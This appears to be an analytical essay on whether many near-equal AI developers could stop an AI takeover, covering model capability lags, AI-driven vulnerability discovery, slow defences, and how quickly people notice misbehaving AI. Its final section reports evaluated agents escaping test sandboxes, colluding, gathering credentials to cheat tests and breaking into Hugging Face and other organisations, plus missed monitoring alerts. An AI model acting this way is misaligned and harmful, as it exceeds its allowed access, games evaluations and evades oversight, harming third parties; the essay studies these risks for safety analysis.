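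OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed very close. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports 166 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, a difference equivalent to less than two months of progress. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. But models with similar scores may not be equally useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded the two companies' next models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The models roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade was 17 percentage points lower than Fable 5.2's.

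From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led Epoch AI's index was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Observers disagreed in 2026 about whether the gap between US and Chinese models was widening or narrowing. In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's view that it was widening. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the shortfall in performance was 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. A shortfall in scores can shrink while the lag in months stays the same, for example if the leading models are already close to the maximum score. But CAISI's own figures also showed a shorter lag. CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2,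 released in June, to be about level with an OpenAI model from December, which puts the lag at roughly six months, down from eight.

### Models that the public cannot use

Published lags compare release dates, but a company has a model before it releases it. If the companies' delays differ, then

public lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

Mythos Preview shows how long the leader can delay a release. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to the model from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not to the exact version that Anthropic launched. On 7 April, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations to use in securing their software, and withheld it from everyone else because of its hacking ability. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, became generally available on 9 June. Unless a rival secretly had an equally strong model, Anthropic alone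 had this level of capability for six weeks, and then shared it only with its chosen partners for another nine.

The table above leaves out Mythos Preview because Epoch had no score for it. By converting Anthropic's index to Epoch's, scaling01 estimated its score at 161, with a range of 158 to 166. That score would have put Anthropic first in May instead of third. A follower that matched Fable 5 four months after its release would have been seven and a half months behind Anthropic's staff.

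OpenAI holds back stronger models too, so the two companies' delays partly cancel out when outsiders compare their models. The delays matter more in comparisons with companies that release their best models quickly. Safety testing can add to the leader's delay, and scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough testing makes their lead over China look about another month shorter than it is.

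When the follower delays a release, the public lag overstates the gap. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so measuring the lag to the release of the weights instead of the announcement can add 11 days. Companies may also never publish the weights of their best models. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scored 141 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150, without publishing the weights. The open-weight lag therefore partly reflects companies' willingness to publish weights.

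Safety restrictions can also distort scores. A model that refuses some test questions, or passes them to a weaker model, looks less capable than it is. This exaggerates the gap when the follower has the stricter safeguards and understates it when the leader does. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the British and American institutes switched off the safeguards on the American models for their joint test of Kimi K3.

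### Scores without equal ability or computing power

Training on a stronger model's answers (distillation) may raise a follower's test scores more than its ability, because the questions used probably resemble popular tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as one reason Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general scores would predict. The evidence is indirect, since tuning to public benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

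Unfamiliar tests tend to show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models look at photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. A takeover attempt or the defence against one would involve many tasks that no developer had practised for.

Followers can match an older model's score with far less computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. By Epoch's rough estimates, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations for Kimi K2.5 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, more than 80 times as many.

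A company with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies of an equally demanding model. As scaling01 points out, in a real conflict a million of the latest chips would count for far more than a smaller stock of old ones, even if both sides had equally good models. A follower could not count on renting the chips it lacked, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply. A defender with a near-equal model but few chips might be able to guard only a few of the networks that an attacker could reach.

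### How crowded the frontier is

The second premise requires several developers to stay close to the leader. At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are within about two months of each other, and Google is probably not far behind. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are perhaps three to eight months behind, depending on the test. Computing power is much more concentrated than this list of developers suggests. The Chinese companies are also less independent than they appear, since some of them learn from American models' outputs.

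The lag has been fairly stable when measured in months. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Raschka's figures for individual models show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. Using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months. The task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so this lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as open-weight models can. For open-weight models, the task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla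 campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On Epoch's index, scaling01's trend lines for China and the United States never cross.

A stable lag is less reassuring when progress speeds up. Epoch AI dates a speedup to April 2024, and since then a lag of the same length has meant almost twice as large a gap in capability. Based on METR's estimate for Anthropic, that gap may have since doubled again.

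Suppose an open-weight developer's public releases trail the leader's by four months. If the developer releases its models immediately while the leader waits three and a half months, as Anthropic did, the true lag is seven and a half months. If progress is running at double speed, that lag equals 15 months of ordinary progress, which in the earlier illustration would be enough to defeat an unprepared world but not a prepared one. Between OpenAI and Anthropic, a two-month lead at the same speed equals only four months of ordinary progress. So for now, the second premise depends much more on two or three American companies staying level with each other than on the larger group behind them.

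## Tests of AI systems at finding software vulnerabilities

If one AI is four or eight months of progress ahead of another, we still don't know what it could do to a defender who relies on the weaker one. The best evidence comes from computer security, because attackers and defenders search the same programs for the same mistakes, and public databases record many of the results. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never allowed. An attacker also needs an exploit, which is a working way to use the flaw.

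Suppose defenders search all their important programs with the best AI they can get and fix every flaw it finds, though in practice they often fail to do this. The crowded-world argument then depends on how many flaws remain that only the attacker's stronger AI can find. If almost none remain, a nearly equal AI protects defenders very well, but if hundreds do, a small advantage in capability may be enough for the attacker to break in.

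### Sparse or dense flaws

Security researchers have debated for about twenty years whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing a flaw leaves noticeably fewer for an attacker if flaws are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes two well-known positions. Dan Geer, who raised the question in a 2014 conference talk, thought flaws were scarce enough for somebody to corner the world market in them. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that removing the easy ones still greatly improves security.

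Early data were mixed on whether finding flaws in software uses up the supply. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, describe a study by Eric Rescorla in which people kept finding flaws in two web server programs at a roughly constant rate, as if the supply were inexhaustible. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD through 15 releases over seven and a half years. Reports of flaws in its oldest code became less frequent, although the median flaw had survived for at least 2.6 years.

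Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos also prove that the number of flaws in software can be infinite. Their proof is a 622-line program that writes another faulty module every time it runs. This rules out a universal upper limit but doesn't help estimate how many flaws a browser or a power station's control system contains. Their figures on exploitation, which suggest that attackers exploit fewer than 6 per cent of published flaws, are more useful here.

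Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) suggests that thorough searching can secure one widely used program, such as the Chrome browser, but that there is an enormous amount of other code and people keep writing more. Defenders may therefore be able to protect a few targets very well while leaving many others exposed.

AI has not settled the debate over whether software flaws are dense or in limited supply. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of public vulnerability records. Where the faulty code could be dated, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in late 2026 as in 2025, and the study saw no sign that the supply was running out. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* takes the thousands of flaws that AI has found in heavily checked programs as confirmation that flaws are dense. But we would also expect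 a surge at the start of a much better search of a limited supply, so the better test is whether reports fall once the search has gone on for some time.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) argues that "the defects are finite" in its Firefox browser because engineers designed it in separate parts that people can reason about. Mozilla had not seen AI find any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If there is a limit to how hard flaws are to find, an AI far beyond human level gains nothing from its extra ability once defenders can find the hardest ones. However, Mozilla's evidence came from a model that it considered about as good as the best human researchers, so it couldn't have shown what a much stronger model would find.

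Mozilla also warns that code written with AI might become too complicated for people to understand. *X.js* (2026), a study of packages for the programming platform Node.js, gives possible early signs of trouble in new code. It reports that almost half of the security advisories published in 2026 concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package. In each year up to 2024, the share was at most 10 per cent. The increase could be due to AI-written code or to more thorough searching for flaws with AI.

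### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A reader commenting under Schneier on Security's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* pointed out in 2015 that the value of patching depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws, as well as on how dense the flaws are. If they find the same ones, patching works even when flaws are dense, but it can fail even when flaws are sparse if their methods lead them to different ones.

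*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured this overlap by counting flaws that two independent parties had reported. These made up 12.7 per cent of a set of more than 2,600 flaws. The share was 10.8 per cent for Chrome (195 of 1,798) and 21.9 per cent for Android (77 of 352), but only 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library (2 of 57). Earlier estimates were lower. Ozment found just under 8 per cent for Microsoft products, and a RAND study of a private collection of flaws found that others publicly reported 5.76 per cent of them within a year.

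These figures underestimate how often people would eventually find the same flaw, because hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a patch is public. Even so, they suggest that in the past, defenders left most of an attacker's secret flaws in place for a long time.

The overlap between two searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws exist. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* explains the method with frogs. If you catch 41 frogs in a pond, mark and release them, then later catch 62 and find that 6 are marked, the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424 frogs. But the method assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch, and it misses any that live too deep for either net. Flaws that only a stronger AI can find are like those deep frogs, so comparing the results of two weaker AIs won't reveal them.

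Tests that have weaker models look for flaws a stronger system has already found are more informative. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had found with AI in eight open-source projects. Each model searched the relevant files four times, and the best model found 65 of the flaws. When the models also received a briefing about the code, all ten missed 11 of the flaws, nine of which were in projects written in C.

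*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) ran a similar test on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two of the six in the files it was assigned, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. The weaker models together missed about one flaw in nine in the first test, while the best of them missed two-thirds in this one. Six flaws are too few for a reliable estimate, but a stronger model's lead probably matters much more for the hardest flaws.

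Both tests made the weaker models' job easier by telling them where to look. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that finding a known flaw in the right part of a program is not equivalent to finding it during an unguided search of a large program. Simecek and colleagues, who all worked for or with AISLE, also acknowledge that the models may have seen the published flaws in training. However, 62 per cent of the successes in their test came from models that found the flaw in only some of the four attempts, so a weaker AI that misses a flaw once may well find it if it keeps searching.

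### A model of the remaining flaws

A simple model shows how the number of flaws and the size of the margin combine. Suppose 200 flaws remain after defenders have fixed everything their AI can find, and each month of extra capability exposes 5 per cent of those still hidden. An attacker whose AI is *m* months of ordinary progress ahead can then find

200 × (1 − 0.95^*m*)

flaws. A six-month margin exposes about 53 and a twelve-month margin about 92. Nobody has measured either the 200 or the 5 per cent, so the table varies them.

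| Flaws remaining | Exposed per month of margin | Found with 2 months | Found with 6 months | Found with 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 20 | 53 | 92 |
| 200 | 1% | 4 | 12 | 23 |
| 200 | 10% | 38 | 94 | 144 |
| 20 | 5% | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 195 | 530 | 919 |

Flaws also differ in difficulty. If each month exposes 10 per cent of the remaining flaws in the easier half of the 200 and 1 per cent of those in the harder half, a six-month margin still exposes 53. A twelve-month margin exposes 83 instead of 92, because fewer easy flaws remain in the later months.

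Most flaws are of little use to an attacker. Suppose only one in fifty would give access to an important system. If 200 flaws remain, an attacker with a six-month margin has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of these useful flaws, rising to 84 per cent with a twelve-month margin. If only 20 flaws remain, the chance with a six-month margin is about 10 per cent. Removing most of the flaws in advance therefore greatly reduces the attacker's chances, even if the attacker's AI remains stronger.

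*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats hidden flaws as a pool that shrinks when people find or remove them and grows when programmers add new ones. Suppose the defenders' AI improves at its ordinary pace, and each month its progress exposes 5 per cent of the pool while new code adds 10 flaws that the AI can't yet find. The pool then settles at 200 flaws, because 5 per cent of 200 is 10, the number added each month.

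In this version, doubling the speed of progress eventually leaves an attacker with a four-month lead finding slightly fewer flaws. At the original speed, the attacker can find whatever the defenders will find in the existing code over the next four months, which is about 37 of the 200 flaws. At double the speed, the same lead is worth eight months of ordinary progress, but the defenders also clear the pool twice as fast. The pool eventually settles at about 100 flaws, and the attacker finds about 35 of them.

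The transition is more dangerous because the pool still holds 200 flaws just after the speedup, and an eight-month margin exposes 67 of them. If AI also doubles the number of new flaws programmers add, the attacker continues to find almost 70. In the model, defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it, so real defenders would do worse.

### Claude Mythos Preview and earlier tests

Researchers need to know how many flaws a program contains to measure how many an AI misses, so some tests use planted flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the organisers put flaws into open-source projects for competing AI systems to find and repair. Lbath and colleagues write that by 2025 those systems were among a growing number that could find and patch flaws in open-source software. But planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have survived years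 of expert checking.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on security puzzles and simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the attacks. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, gives the figures. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier. One simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't measure how the model would do against people or AIs trying to stop it.

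Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to develop exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the models were equally good, partly because they had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests. On the newer ExploitBench, which measures progress towards working exploits for 41 known browser flaws, Mosk cites scores of 57 for Mythos Preview and 41 for GPT-5.5.

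For this one skill, the jump *J* was about seven months, which matters for the first premise of the crowded-world argument, that capability rises without large jumps. Seven months is less than the 12-month margin that was enough against an unprepared world in the illustration, but it would have more than doubled the gap between developers who were otherwise four months apart.

Epoch AI was less sure about the ability to find flaws. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, the number of serious flaws published by 21 large companies and projects rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if given as much funding.

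Two projects show how much the number of flaws found depends on the program. Mozilla searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 flaws. It then used an early version of Mythos Preview, which found another 271. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

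With a six-month margin and the model's rate of 5 per cent a month, those results would mean that Firefox had about 1,000 flaws left before the second search and curl had about four. The calculation is very rough, because Mozilla may have searched much harder the second time. Still, it suggests that flaws can be much denser in one well-protected program than in another, and that weaker AI can sometimes leave a stronger one with little to find.

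### How far open-weight models lag in security

In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In the 32-step attack, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025, but GLM-5.2 had only matched models released before Mythos Preview's jump.

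In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Lbath and colleagues estimated it at about eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10, based on twelve security benchmarks. They also cite a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 developed complete exploits in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out only four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, so on that test open-weight models had nearly caught up in that time.

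AISI also tracks the length of security tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a model six months behind the leader can complete tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader can, compared with about 40 per cent at the faster rate.

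Most discussions of these lags assume that the defenders have the better AI. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare before anyone, including criminals, can download an AI as capable as today's best and remove its safeguards. In a takeover attempt, the attacker might instead be a leading company's newest AI. A hospital that relied on open-weight AI would then be six months or more behind the attacker, which would expose at least 53 flaws in the first version of the model. If the hospital could use the second-best company's AI, which is about two months behind, about 20 flaws would be exposed.

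### The defenders' advantages and the attacker's

Software companies can search their own source code, while outsiders often have only the finished program. This seems to have helped companies in 2026, when Lbath and colleagues found that companies and projects published 2.8 times as many flaws in their own software as they had the year before, while third parties such as independent researchers published 1.6 times as many as they had. But anyone can read open-source code, and a dangerous AI might already have access to a company's private code because the company uses it for programming.

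Defenders may also get a new model first, as Anthropic's partners did. Mosk compared large American companies that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian companies that had none. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of these companies' flaws within a month, and that share then fell by about two-thirds. Mosk concludes that AI helped defenders find flaws before attackers could use them.

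However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. It should have fallen if the companies were removing flaws that attackers were about to use, so they may have mostly found flaws that no attacker was going to use. But exploited flaws are so rare that a modest fall would be hard to detect. Early access also does not help defenders if the new model itself is the attacker.

Extra computing power is more useful in that case, because it can partly make up for a weaker model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that found the length of security tasks AI could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens per task instead of two million, this length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At that pace, using five times as much computing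 had the same effect as about ten months of progress.

Using several different models helps too. In the test by Simecek and colleagues, three cheap models found 70 flaws in twelve passes altogether for $66, while the best single model found 65 in four passes for $128. But even forty passes by ten models missed the 11 hardest flaws. Defenders also have to spread their computing over every program an attacker might choose, while the attacker can concentrate on one.

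The attacker's greatest advantage is that one way in may be enough. Suppose an attacker knows of ten flaws, each sufficient for an attack, and defenders have a 90 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that they fix all ten is 35 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if they have a 99 per cent chance of fixing each flaw. These figures assume that the chances are independent, but defenders who all use similar AI would tend to miss the same flaws.

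Layers of protection help defenders. Firefox, for example, keeps each website in a separate compartment, so an attacker who gets past one barrier still has to break through another. An attacker with a 65 per cent chance of finding a useful flaw in each of three independent layers has about a 27 per cent chance of getting through all three. Defenders may also notice the attack and respond before it spreads.

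In a real attack in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. The attackers found a way in that the defenders had missed, but weaker AI still helped the defenders once the attack was under way.

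## The record of defences and responses in deployed systems

In 2026, AI found flaws much faster than people fixed them, whereas the previous section's model of hidden flaws assumed that defenders fix each flaw as soon as their AI finds it. The hardening time *H* has to be shorter than the warning *T*, and most of *H* comes after the discovery, while people check the report, write a fix and install it.

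### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws has risen from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The share could also rise, because turning a flaw into a working attack takes skill and time, and Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend in that skill.

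Some large companies have fixed flaws on a similar scale. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed that many in October alone, or about 45 a day. That is more than it had fixed in any earlier full year. Microsoft owns the code, pays the programmers and can send updates straight to its customers' computers.

Open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, have had more trouble fixing flaws. Anthropic gave organisations in its Project Glasswing programme early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. It also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks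 it had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to the projects' maintainers, as Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. At the average pace since April, about 31 fixes a month, fixing those would take 13 years.

The real record is probably better than the ledger suggests. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and maintainers usually publish a flaw only when they have a fix. The ledger also omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Those fixes could be most of the programme's work, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across Glasswing. Outsiders can't tell how many of those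 the partners have fixed.

Part of the delay comes before maintainers are told about a flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had enough staff to check only about 6,000 by hand. At that rate, checking the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years. Anthropic now offers to scan projects that ask for it, which VulnCheck says shifts much of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, the heavily checked program in which Mythos Preview had found so little, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

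Maintainers who can tell which flaws matter can fix those first and leave the rest for later. If attackers were going to exploit 1.4 per cent of the 4,866 waiting flaws, that would be about 68, and a maintainer who fixed 217 at random would catch only about three of them. The number may be smaller, because VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just 2 of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. But waiting is still risky, because an unfixed flaw doesn't necessarily stay secret. The ledger's count of duplicates, flaws that somebody else had also found, rose from 2 to 1,670 in the same eight weeks, though some of that rise may be late bookkeeping.

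### The PHP emergency

One case in October 2026 shows the whole sequence from discovery to attack. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run commands on a web server. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had told the developers about the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models.

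Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers already knew of the PHP vulnerability in 2024. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit it to 17 October, four days before the patches, and describes mass activity soon after the patches.

Website operators then had to install the fixes. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. The fixes covered four versions of the language, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated ones. Some organisations protected themselves more quickly by temporarily limiting access to their sites. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, names the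 BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among them. A broadcaster can do this for a day with little harm, but a hospital or a payment system may not be able to.

The damage seems to have been limited. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. This fits Arghire's account if most of the mass activity was scanning and failed attempts. It is harder to reconcile with the headline of Ferreira's article nine days later, which described the exploit as ravaging servers. The attacks may have achieved so little because of the mass patching worldwide that Kerner (2026) describes in *PHP2Shell explained*, and attackers may also have been unready.

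For the crowded-world argument, the two years matter more than the four days. Defenders had a very long warning by the standards of any AI takeoff, but they acted on it only after AI audits had brought the flaw back to their attention. The audits helped, but a maintainer with enough time could have removed the danger in 2024 without AI.

### Slower defences

Patching a web server is one of the easier defences to deploy. Others involve equipment that people rarely update, or need factories, clinical trials and construction.

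Embedded devices, the small computers inside pumps, medical monitors and factory controllers, often do not update automatically, and their owners may have to stop a production line to update them. In July 2019, the security company Armis disclosed 11 flaws in VxWorks, an operating system for such devices. In December 2020, it reported that 97 per cent of the affected industrial devices were still unpatched.

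Replacing cryptography takes longer still. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. The American standards agency NIST asked for designs that would resist such a computer in December 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024. Its draft plan from November 2024 would ban the vulnerable methods after 2035. Organisations need the time because they first have to find every product that uses the old methods, and suppliers have to change many of those products. In late November 2026, American officials urged a faster switch because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

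Defences against engineered diseases, which figure in many takeover scenarios, have similar delays. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine in December. Half the world's people had received a dose by about November 2021. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants future vaccines to be ready for authorisation within 100 days of obtaining a virus's genome.

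Filtering indoor air would protect people against many diseases, including ones nobody has identified. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in July 2023, more than three years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, although writing it took only about six months. The standard is voluntary, and building owners still have to install the equipment. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 36,000 schools needed to repair or replace their heating and ventilation systems.

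The table compares these times with a four-month lead, about the average gap Epoch AI found between the best open-weight models and the leading models.

| Defence | Period | Months | Multiple of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in 100 days (a target) | Genome to a vaccine ready for authorisation | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Flaws reported by Anthropic | Start of Glasswing to 2 November 2026, with about 4 per cent marked fixed | 7, unfinished | over 1.7 |
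| Covid-19 vaccine | Genome to first authorisation | 11 | 2.7 |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Genome to a dose for half the world | 22 | 5.5 |
| VxWorks devices | Disclosure to December 2020, with 3 per cent patched | 17, unfinished | over 4 |
| PHP flaw | Maintainers' first knowledge to fix | about 24 | 6 |
| Clean indoor air | Start of the pandemic to a voluntary standard | 40 | 10 |
| Quantum-resistant cryptography | Call for designs to planned end of the switch | 228 | 57 |

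A careful leader can use its lead to help others prepare, as Anthropic tried to do with Glasswing. Only the vaccine target would fit into the four months, but nobody has met it yet, and even if someone did, people would still be waiting for their doses. If the leader's own AI is the attacker, defenders may not get those four months.

However, people can start working on defences before the lead begins. Cryptographers began replacing vulnerable methods years before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break them. Most of the other times include long stretches when hardly anyone was working on the problem, so they overstate how long an urgent effort would take. A government that expected dangerous AI in three years and started installing air filters today might have many of them in place by then, but it probably wouldn't if it waited for a demonstration of the danger.

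### How quickly people notice misbehaving AI

Some defences also depend on people noticing that an AI is misbehaving. The best-documented test of this is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several models with reduced safeguards could exploit security flaws, in test environments meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents got around this separation and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

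Most of the agents were looking for ways to cheat on their test, but some started collecting passwords and access for the group's general use. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May, during an earlier training run. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw such messages and forbidden internet access. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on duty then let the evaluation continue. In early July, after an outage, the security team rebuilt the service that the agents had been misusing, but the people in charge did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. The rebuild was finished on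 8 July, and agents were back on the internet that day. OpenAI began stopping the tests after another alert on 19 July, and linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

The full delay was 69 days, more than half of a four-month lead. Most of it occurred because people who had seen a warning sign didn't pass it on or act on it, which better monitoring software alone would not have fixed.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* attributes the detection to software that watched for unusual behaviour across Hugging Face's infrastructure. This supports the crowded-world argument, since a defender outside OpenAI caught what OpenAI had missed. But the agents took only about a day to spread from their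 first foothold to several groups of servers.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models could reach those systems because a mistake had connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet. The earliest case dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

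That search missed a case from January, which Anthropic found after more records turned up in August (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

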